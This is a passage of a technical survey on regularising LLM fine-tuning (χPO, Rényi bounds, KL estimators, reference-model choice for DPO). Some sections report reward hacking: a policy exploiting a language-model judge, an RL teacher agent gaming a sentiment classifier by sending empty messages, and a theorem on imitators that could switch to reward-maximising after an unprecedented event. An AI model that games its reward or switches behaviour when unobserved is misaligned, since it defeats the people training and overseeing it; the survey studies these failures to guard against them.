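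*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. It proves that, for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the gain in reward finite. Picking the best of n responses from the reference has a similar safeguard, because no response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference.

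They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Since common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, they made the tails heavy by raising the reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. But all the runs used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty rather than from how the penalty treats the tail.

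### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, bring the chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one function. Their method, χPO, replaces log w in the DPO loss with

φ(w) = w + log w.

The change comes from maximising the average reward minus β KL minus (β/2)χ². At the optimum, the reward equals βφ(w) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the DPO derivation still works with φ in place of the logarithm. The KL term is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can make a probability exactly zero, and the formula then no longer holds.

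For large w, the new term dominates. The average of w over the reference is 1, so at least one response has w no greater than 1 and φ(w) no greater than 1. If rewards span a range R, φ(w) is then at most 1 + R/β for every response, and so is w. With KL alone, the corresponding limit is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000. For the 80% preference used in earlier sections, with β = 0.1 and the rejected response kept at its reference probability, DPO's target makes the preferred response a million times as likely as it is under the reference, and χPO's target makes it about 12 times as likely.

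Small ratios get no such protection. φ(w) behaves like log w when w is small, so rejected responses can still lose almost all their probability. Huang and colleagues clip the difference in scores, so a pair stops affecting training once its gap is wide enough. The implicit reward of a model trained this way is β(w + log w), not β log w.

The guarantee for χPO relies on single-policy coverage. For any policy π′ that we want to match, let C = 1 + χ²(π′‖π_ref). With n preference pairs sampled from the reference and a well-chosen β, the average reward of the χPO policy falls short of that of π′ by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n). The reference therefore needs to cover only π′ well, whereas comparable guarantees for DPO require it to cover every policy that training might produce.

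If the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference's responses, its average error on a policy's responses is at most about ε√(1 + χ²). The proof uses a chi-squared penalty of (β/2)χ², which grows faster than this bound, so for any policy the bound exceeds the penalty by at most ε²/(2β) + β/2. A KL penalty grows too slowly for this argument to work, as the 1% example shows.

The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the optimum, and bounded implicit rewards. The constant in its bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β also depends on C, which nobody knows, and a default choice of β gives the weaker bound C/√n.

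Huang and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with four responses. A safe response has a reference probability of one half and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of pairs in the data, and one has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. The fourth response is common and has a reward of 0. With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. There is then no evidence of which is better, and the learned reward may favour the wrong one. If it does, DPO's policy at β = 0.05 would produce the wrong rare response 96% of the time and earn an average reward of 0.02, while χPO's would produce it 0.5% of the time and earn 0.497. DPO would earn 0.47 with β = 0.15, but a developer would have to know to choose that value.

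In their experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods are indistinguishable at the standard setting in the first row. χPO tolerates a bad β or too much training far better, but it can still overtrain, as its fall to 48.0% shows. The comparison uses the same β for both methods, although χPO's penalty is stronger at the same β, so the table shows that χPO is more robust to the setting rather than that its best result is better.

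### What the stronger penalty costs

The three-response example from the first section shows the drawback of the KL penalty when the reward is right. The reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| | KL, β = 1 | χPO, β = 1 | χPO, β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w for A | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| w for B | 2.23 | 1.48 | 2.52 |
| w for C | 6.06 | 2.12 | 4.75 |
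| Average reward | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

At the same β, χPO loses most of the improvement over the reference's average of 0.11. Lowering β restores the improvement, and the policy then relies more on B and less on C.

Lowering β helps less when the good response is very rare. Suppose the reference solves a mathematics problem once in a million attempts, and a reliable checker gives correct solutions a reward of 1 and everything else 0. At β = 0.05, the KL-penalised optimum solves the problem 99.8% of the time, while the χPO optimum solves it about 18 times in a million. A chi-squared penalty restrains every large ratio as if it probably came from a reward error. This is sensible when a learned reward scores unfamiliar text, but when the reward is trustworthy it keeps correct solutions rare for no benefit.

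The guarantee also depends on the assumption that preferences follow some reward. Huang and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no algorithm can achieve a guarantee based on single-policy coverage alone, because preferences could, for example, be circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

Later work has mostly refined the theory. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to private and corrupted preference labels. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) qualifies the case against KL by proving that a KL-regularised learner can also succeed under single-policy coverage if it scores uncertain responses pessimistically. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), comparable guarantees without pessimism need coverage of all policies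 or contain a factor that can grow exponentially in 1/β. These papers measure success by the penalised objective, whereas Huang and colleagues measure it by reward alone, so their results don't conflict. The KL penalty doesn't itself provide caution about uncertain rewards, but a developer can add that separately.

### When the reference is itself an imitation

In practice, the reference is a network that only approximates the people whose text it was trained to predict, although the discussion so far has treated it as a trusted standard. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether a policy that stays close to the reference also stays close to those people.

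A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference need not have a small divergence from trusted demonstrators, even when the demonstrators' divergence from the reference is small, because KL divergences don't satisfy a triangle inequality. Suppose the demonstrators never take some action, and the reference and the policy both take it 0.5% of the time. The demonstrators' divergence from the reference is 0.005 nats and the policy's is zero, but the policy's divergence from the demonstrators is infinite.

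Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. For any such program, there is a second that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximising reward. The second is longer only by the code needed to describe the event, the reward and the switch. Because the two have made the same predictions so far, past data cannot lower the second program's weight relative to the first. The imitator must therefore assign some probability to the switch, however trustworthy the demonstrators were.

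A policy trained by reinforcement learning can exploit that probability. If the extra code takes 30 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of around one in a billion. A policy that always switches incurs a KL penalty of about 21 nats, but only once, however long it runs afterward. A policy that switches 1% of the time incurs 0.15 nats. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, which happens extremely slowly.

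No real system carries out this idealised reasoning, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a dialogue and Mixtral played the student. A sentiment classifier rewarded the agent when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the agent's architecture capped the total KL divergence from it at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

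The agent learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to send empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent used most of its KL budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to further silence, so each additional empty turn added almost nothing to the KL divergence. GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified model's teaching as better in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 88.7% with the 20-nat agent.

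A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a pattern that occurs once in 22,000 conversations occur every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps ignoring the student like this, so the agent was probably further from human teachers than from Mixtral. They could not inspect the data to check that judgement. The theorem is alarming only if high-reward behaviour is generally simple, which the experiment doesn't show.

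In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower. Developers should therefore track the total divergence over a response or conversation rather than the average per token. These budgets were tight by that measure, since Song and colleagues' DPO summarisers diverged more than twice as much in much shorter texts.

### The smallest probabilities are the least reliable

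Reward errors and imitation errors both do their damage where the reference's probabilities are very small. A penalty on w can restrain a policy only to the extent that those probabilities are accurate, and ordinary training barely constrains them. If a reference puts a total probability of 10⁻⁶ on responses that its trusted writers would never produce, its training loss rises by only a millionth of a nat per response. But a policy can then produce those responses 1% of the time with a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.08 nats.

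A chi-squared penalty is more sensitive to the reference's probabilities than a KL penalty is. Suppose the reference gives a response probability 10⁻⁶ when it should give 10⁻¹². If the policy writes that response 1% of the time, the error lowers the KL divergence from 0.22 to 0.08 nats and the chi-squared divergence from 10⁸ to 100. The chi-squared penalty still restrains the policy more, even though the error makes it a million times smaller.

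Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is a worse constraint than KL because it ignores how rare a response is under the reference. Moving 1% of probability adds about 0.01 to the distance, whatever probabilities the reference assigns. Cohen and colleagues prove that when total variation distance is limited, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, even if the reference perfectly copies the demonstrators.

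They propose changing the reference to a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every explanation of the demonstrators' behavior that remains reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations assigns. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the pessimistic reference gives it 0. As long as the true explanation is among those kept, the reference never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do, so any policy within a KL budget of the reference is within the same budget of the demonstrators.

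The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. In theory, it needs help less often over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, so this proposal has no experimental support. A collection of separately trained models could approximate one, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same explanation.

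### Why KL penalties often work anyway

Still, there is a good deal of evidence that the ordinary KL penalty helps. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and scored it with a larger one, tuning the strength of each penalty separately. The starting model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The scores for the two penalties differ by less than the spread between KL runs, so nearly all the benefit came from having a penalty at all.

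Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison using Qwen 2.5 models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their alternative, gradient regularisation, uses no reference model. It penalises the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward, where they argue errors are more likely.

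| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, 1.5B (win rate) | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| General instructions, 3B (win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with a language model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K with rule-based checking, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with rule-based checking, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

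The KL penalty helps most when the policy can exploit flaws in the reward. Without it, the policy trained against a language model judge became almost useless at mathematics. With rule-based checking, the penalty made the smaller model worse, which fits the recent practice of dropping it for such tasks. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) similarly reports that a KL penalty greatly improved the policy's performance with an ordinary reward model but reduced it with a deliberately pessimistic one.

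The limits of sampling help explain why such a weak constraint works. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy writes during training, and a response with a probability of 10⁻¹² will not turn up in a million samples. The optimal policy may give that response a probability of 1%, but training has no direct way to reach that policy. The danger is greater when a series of more likely responses leads to the rare one, each with a slightly higher reward than the last. The silent teacher presumably arose this way, since a conversation with one empty turn is far more common than one with only empty turns.

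## How accurately can the KL penalty be measured from samples?

The examples above used exact KL divergences. For a real language model, the divergence is a sum over every possible response, so developers estimate it from responses sampled from the policy during training. The estimate has to be close to the true value, and its gradient has to move the policy in the right direction. An estimator that is correct on average can still have the wrong gradient.

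### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that need only one sample from the policy:

k1 = log w, k2 = ½(log w)², k3 = 1/w − 1 + log w.

For language models, developers usually compute one of these at each token and add up the results.

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition. The average of k3 is the same, because

E_π[1/w] = Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1,

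so the extra term 1/w − 1 averages to zero. The term reduces noise because it is large when log w is low. It also keeps k3 from ever being negative, since k3 is the Bregman gap between the function −log and its tangent at 1. The average of k2 is generally wrong, but k2 and k3 almost coincide when w is close to 1.

The average of 1/w equals 1 only if the policy can produce everything the reference can. If top-p sampling excludes tokens to which the reference gives 10% of its probability, the average falls to 0.9, which makes k3 too low by 0.1 at that position.

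Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives bias and standard deviation relative to the true divergence.

| True KL (nats) | Measure | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Bias | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.005 | Standard deviation | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | Bias | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Standard deviation | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 |

In the first case, reaching a standard error of 10% takes 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. But k3's advantage disappears as the distributions move apart. If the two means are d apart and both standard deviations are 1, the variance of k1 is d² and that of k3 is exp(d²) − 1 − d². Beyond a divergence of about 0.63 nats, k3 has the higher variance. At 2 nats, its standard deviation is 3.5 times the true value, while k1's equals the true value.

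### Where the large values occur

The three estimators react very differently to tokens on which the models disagree.

| Policy probability | Reference probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | −8.5 | 36.3 | 4,990 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 8.5 | 36.3 | 7.5 |

Because k3 contains the inverse ratio, it becomes very large on tokens that are very unlikely under the policy but still likely under the reference. It grows only logarithmically on tokens that the reference rarely produces.

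Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.0001 and 0.9999. The KL divergence is 0.69 nats. A sample of 1,000 tokens from the policy has a 90% chance of missing the rare one, and the average of k3 is then 0.19. If the rare token appears once, the average jumps to 5.2. The average of k1 is close to 0.69 in both cases. The jump comes from the 1/w term in k3, whose variance is in general χ²(π_ref‖π), the chi-squared divergence with the two models in the opposite order from the KL penalty.

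It therefore matters whether developers apply k3 to tokens or to whole responses. In the earlier 500-token example, the divergence was 5 nats and log w for a whole response had a standard deviation of about 3. If the per-token log-ratios are independent and roughly normal, summing k3 over the tokens lowers the standard deviation to about 0.3 nats. Computing k3 once from the whole response's w raises it to about 140, because variance grows with length. With 64 responses, k1 measures the divergence to within about 0.4 nats and token-level k3 to within 0.04, which is accurate enough for most monitoring.

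*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the k1 average can be negative, although the true divergence never is. It proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which replaces a random quantity with its exact average given part of the sample. Here, the estimator averages over all possible next tokens after each sampled prefix.

### The gradient of an estimate

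To train against the penalty, a developer needs the gradient of the average of k, whichever estimator k is. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that this gradient has two parts:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π].

The second part arises because changing the policy also changes which responses it writes. If a developer adds k to the loss and lets the software differentiate it, the software treats the sampled responses as fixed and computes only the first part. For the three estimators, that part is:

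- k1: E_π[∇log π] = 0
- k2: E_π[log w · ∇log π] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref)
- k3: E_π[(1 − 1/w) ∇log π] = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

So k1 gives no penalty, only noise. The biased estimator k2 gives exactly the right gradient, and k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference's responses. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the term added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any λ leaves the average of the estimate unchanged but multiplies the gradient by λ.

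Forward KL mainly penalises the policy for giving low probability to responses the reference often produces. On a response with a ratio of 10¹⁰, k2 pushes the probability down with a weight of 23, while k3's weight is just under 1. The two penalties therefore have different optima. With forward KL, the optimal ratio is w = β/(λ* − r), where the constant λ* makes the probabilities sum to one. In the report's first example, with β = 1, this gives the following:

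| Response | Reward | Reference | Reverse-KL optimum | Forward-KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.739 | 0.445 |
| B | 1 | 0.09 | 0.201 | 0.088 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 0.061 | 0.467 |

The reverse KL of the last policy is 1.48 nats, twelve times that of the intended optimum. Its rewards also equal −β/w plus a constant instead of β log w plus a constant, so anyone reading the log-ratio as an implicit reward needs to know which estimator the developers used. The formula is only approximate for responses of many tokens. Tang and Munos show that k3 applied token by token doesn't follow the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, because the prefixes come from the policy instead of the reference.

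The difference matters less when the policy stays close to the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, the k3 loss and the correct gradient produced similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while the k3 loss made little progress.

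### Dropped tokens and older samples

For the dropped token in the table, k3's gradient has a weight of −4,999, which strongly pushes the token's probability back up. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, attributes noisy updates and unstable training to such unbounded weights. A second problem is that training batches often come from a slightly older policy, π_old, while k3 is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the policy itself, according to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. The report's remedy addresses both problems.

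DeepSeek multiplies k3 by π/π_old and differentiates the product. The gradient becomes

(π/π_old) · log w · ∇log π,

so the weight on the dropped token, apart from the correction for the older policy, shrinks from −4,999 to −8.5. The multiplication corrects for the older samples and, because the gradient also passes through the new factor, supplies the missing second part. If the software treated the factor as a constant, the samples would be corrected but the penalty would still be forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, which is also unbiased when the samples come from the current policy.

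### Putting the estimate in the reward

The older practice is to subtract β times the estimate from the reward and treat the estimate as a constant. Training then computes only the second part of the gradient, E_π[k ∇log π], which for k1 is the correct reverse-KL gradient. Each token's update also depends on the log-ratios of the tokens after it, which a token-level loss leaves out.

With k3 in the reward, the average gradient is the reverse-KL gradient minus a forward-KL gradient. A sampled token that the policy has nearly dropped should earn a bonus, and with k1 it earns 8.5β. With k3 it gets a penalty of 4,990β instead, which makes the token even rarer and the penalty larger the next time it is sampled.

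In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with β from 0.05 to 1. They also ran asynchronous training, in which the responses come from a policy several updates old. For these runs, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics problems.

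| Configuration | Average gradient with current samples | Training on current samples | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Reverse KL | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β | Unstable |
| k3 in reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Unstable |
| k3 in loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable | Stable |

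Asynchronous training was also unstable without a penalty, so the two configurations that worked helped, even though all four gradients are biased on old samples.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, usually uses k3 in the loss. Training with this loss was stable, but k1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, its average relative gain for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, and for Llama it was 15.9% and 3.7%. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also beat using it in the loss alone.

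Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default. The collapses support avoiding k3 in the reward, and the algebra explains them. The evidence against k3 in the loss is weaker, because the two stable configurations differ in the direction of the KL and in whether later tokens count, and the same β does not give the same penalty strength in both. All the tasks had answers that a program could check, so there was little reward error for a penalty to guard against. Larger β lowered the scores, and in a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty did best.

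*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the estimators on diffusion models, which refine a whole response instead of writing it from left to right. It found that when the estimates were computed on whole responses, only a k2 loss trained stably. This fits the calculations above, since the gradient of k1 averages to zero and k3 contains the inverse ratio of the entire response.

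### Using more than the sampled token

At each position, the three estimators use only the sampled token's probabilities. Using the whole vocabulary would give the exact divergence at that position, but storing 130,000 to 260,000 numbers per token takes too much memory. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, compute the k most likely tokens exactly and sample one token z from the rest:

Σ_{j in top k} π(j) log w(j) + m · log w(z),

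where m is the policy's total probability outside the top k. The average is right for any k, and they prove that the variance is never higher than with a single sampled token. In the two-token example, k = 1 gives 0.69 every time. An unbiased gradient requires a small correction, because the total probability of the top k tokens changes during training.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. Every row after the first also uses a moving-average reference.

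| Penalty | Average accuracy on seven datasets |
|---|---|
| k3 loss, fixed reference | 31.2% |
| k3 loss | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Top-k reverse KL, plus a push towards less likely tokens | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

The k3 loss and top-k forward KL penalize in the same direction, so the 7.5-point gain from top-k forward KL is evidence for using more of the vocabulary. But the forward-KL run used half the learning rate, which may account for part of the gain. With k = 32, dropping the sampled token lowered accuracy only from 42.3% to 42.2%, so including it to remove the remaining bias had little practical value.

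Forward KL clearly beat plain reverse KL here, which also complicates the advice from Shah and colleagues. Zhang and Ba used a β of 0.001, at least fifty times smaller than in the mathematics runs on current samples, and their reference model changed during training. Zhang and Ba also argue that long reasoning tasks should use token-level penalties, but Tang and Munos reduced the divergence fastest by counting later tokens. Both findings can be right, because lowering the KL efficiently and raising accuracy are different goals.

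### What the sample leaves out

No estimator can measure the divergence on responses that are never sampled. In the previous section's example, 1% of the policy's responses are one particular response that is extremely rare under the reference model, and almost all of the 0.22 nats of KL divergence comes from it. A batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of missing this response. The average of k1 is then −0.01, and the average of k3 is 0.00005 with no visible spread. The low-variance k3 values don't reveal that a response is missing, and the penalty does not discourage it in that update.

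Top-k sums help only a little. Suppose the rare response begins with a token that starts one in a thousand of the reference's responses. An exact sum at the first position includes that token even when the policy doesn't sample it, but the first position accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.22 nats. The rest comes from later positions, which the estimator reaches only if the policy samples the start of the response.

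## Which model should serve as the reference?

The reference model is usually the checkpoint where fine-tuning starts, but a developer could instead use the base model, a stronger model, several models at once or a recent copy of the policy. The choice affects how hard the target ratio is to estimate. It also changes the optimal policy, which is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β).

### Coverage, closeness and accuracy

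The denominator of a density ratio should give reasonable probability to everything the numerator produces, because very large ratios weaken both importance sampling and the guarantees of the coverage theorems for DPO. It should be close to the numerator, so that samples from one are informative about the other. It should be accurate where its probabilities are small, because a small absolute error there changes the ratio a lot.

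These aims conflict. Suppose the target policy writes ordinary good answers 98% of the time and unusually valuable ones the other 2%. The reference can be either the base model or a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint that has nearly stopped producing the valuable answers.

| Reference | Ordinary good answers | Rare valuable answers | Other text | KL of target from reference | χ² | Largest w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
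| Base model | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.949 | 2.98 | 19 | 20 |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 0.80 | 0.000001 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 400 | 20,000 |

The checkpoint is much closer by KL divergence, but the base model is better by chi-squared divergence and largest ratio. An error of one in a million would double the checkpoint's probability for the valuable answers but change the base model's by only 0.1%.

A reference close to the target also has a drawback when log w is used as a reward. If the two were equal, w would be 1 everywhere and trivial to estimate, but log w would be 0 for every response and could not distinguish good responses from bad ones.

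### How the reference weights DPO's training pairs

In DPO, the reference also determines how strongly each pair affects training. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, write a pair's weight in the gradient as

σ( β [ log π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) − log π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) ] ).

A pair gets more weight when the reference favours the preferred response more strongly than the policy does. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the bracket is zero and every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With a different reference, the weights differ between pairs from the first step. At β = 0.05, a pair has a weight of 0.88 if its log-odds are 40 nats higher under the reference than under the policy, and 0.12 if they are 40 nats lower.

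Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran early experiments on this dependence. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, a Mistral model and Tulu 2, on UltraFeedback. They first used each model as its own reference and varied β. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last two columns show how often the trained Mistral model ranked new pairs correctly, by its implicit reward and by its plain probabilities.

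| β | Mistral score | Tulu score | Correct by implicit reward | Correct by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | – | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate | 76.6% | 70.4% |

At β = 0.1, a common setting at the time, the implicit reward ranked most pairs correctly, but the policy still gave the rejected response the higher probability about half the time. The starting model usually favoured the rejected response, and the penalty kept the policy close to that model. A smaller β let the policy move further away, which improved its answers until β was so small that the model broke down.

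The breakdown point differed between the two models and was close to the best setting. As β fell, the probabilities of a small group of tokens changed drastically, some by an average of 10 nats, or a factor of 22,000. Among common tokens, the one that ends a response lost the most probability, so the answers grew longer.

### Stronger references

Liu, Liu and Cohan then replaced the reference with a stronger model, keeping the best β for each combination.

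| Model trained | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

The stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the model in training (Tulu 2 derives from Llama 2). Liu and colleagues suggest that the two models must be similar enough to be compatible, but their evidence is weak because they tested only four combinations and had no measure of similarity. The models did not need to share a tokenizer (Tulu's differs from Llama 3's), because DPO uses only the probabilities of whole responses. Per-token ratios are undefined when the tokenizers differ.

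Mistral's gain may come more from imitating the stronger reference than from better preference learning. The best β with that reference was 1, about a hundred times larger than before. At that setting, a pair loses nearly all its weight once the policy separates the two responses by a few nats more than the reference does, so training mostly moves the policy toward the reference. The trained model scored 20.3, about the same as the reference's 20.6.

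### Using the trained model as a guide

Pre-DPO obtains a better reference without another developer's model. It first trains the starting model with an ordinary method. It then trains a fresh copy of the starting model with DPO on the same pairs, using the first trained model as the reference. Pairs that the model learned well in the first run start with weights above 0.5, and pairs that it failed to learn or ranked backwards start lower. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO is the reference-free method mentioned earlier with BPO.

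| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO guided by DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO guided by SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The average gain is 2.5 points, and on Arena-Hard it is 2.6. Extra computation does not explain these gains, because a second pass of ordinary DPO brought the two Llama models only to 11.0 and 35.2.

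A weaker effective penalty is another possible explanation. If the first run reached its optimum with β₁, the guide is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β₁), where π₀ is the starting model. The second run's target is then π₀ exp(r/β₁ + r/β₂), the same as that of a single run with 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂. For Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, both runs used 0.05, which is equivalent to a single run at 0.025. For the base model, the values were 0.005 and 0.05, equivalent to 0.0045, which is barely weaker than the first run's penalty. So for the base model, at least, the gain probably comes from the weights or something else about how training proceeds. But 0.005 was also the smallest value Pan and colleagues tried for ordinary DPO, and a smaller one might have done better.

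Another Pre-DPO experiment split UltraFeedback into halves and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each. On the first half, ordinary DPO scored 11.6. Pre-DPO scored 13.9 with a guide trained on the same half and 12.9 with a guide trained on the other half. On the second half, the corresponding scores were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8. Pre-DPO's advantage nearly vanished on the second half, so it may depend a good deal on the data.

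### Dropping the denominator

SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, scaled by β: (β/|y|) log π(y|x), where |y| is the number of tokens. It requires the preferred response to outscore the rejected one by a margin γ. Since log π = log w + log π_ref, where w = π/π_ref is the density ratio, a score without the reference includes log π_ref as well as log w, so a response scores higher simply because it was likely before fine-tuning.

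Suppose people prefer an unusual answer to a bland one, both 100 tokens long, and the starting model gives them log-probabilities of −120 and −60. DPO gives the pair a starting weight of 0.5, and any shift towards the unusual answer counts as progress. With typical SimPO settings of β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2, the unusual answer must gain 60 nats relative to the bland one to match it, and another 48 to reach the margin, before the pair's weight falls to 0.5. Such large changes fit Pan and colleagues' warning that SimPO carries a greater risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which training erases earlier abilities.

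SimPO clearly beat DPO on the two base models in the Pre-DPO table but not on the two instruct models. Pan and colleagues suggest that response length matters here. The two responses in each pair differed in length by an average of 47% for the base models, compared with 30% and 22% for the instruct models. SimPO divides by length, which helps more when lengths differ more, so its advantage may come from that division and not from dropping the reference.

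Liu and colleagues removed only the reference from DPO. Their Mistral model scored 12.8, compared with 16.3 for DPO, and its answers were twice as long. The best β was 100. At that value, a pair has a weight near 1 if the policy gives the rejected response a log-probability even a tenth of a nat higher than the preferred response, and near 0 if the preferred response is higher by that much.

Reference-free DPO is DPO with a uniform reference, which gives every string of tokens the same probability. This reference covers every string, but it is extremely far from any useful policy. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/β), so only the reward can make fluent text more likely. If one string in 10²⁰⁰ were fluent and fluency added 10 units of reward, then at β = 0.1 fluency would multiply a string's probability by exp(100), which is only about 10⁴³, and the optimal policy would still almost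 always write gibberish. Reference-free training must therefore depend on the starting point and on stopping early to keep the model fluent.

### Aligning before distilling

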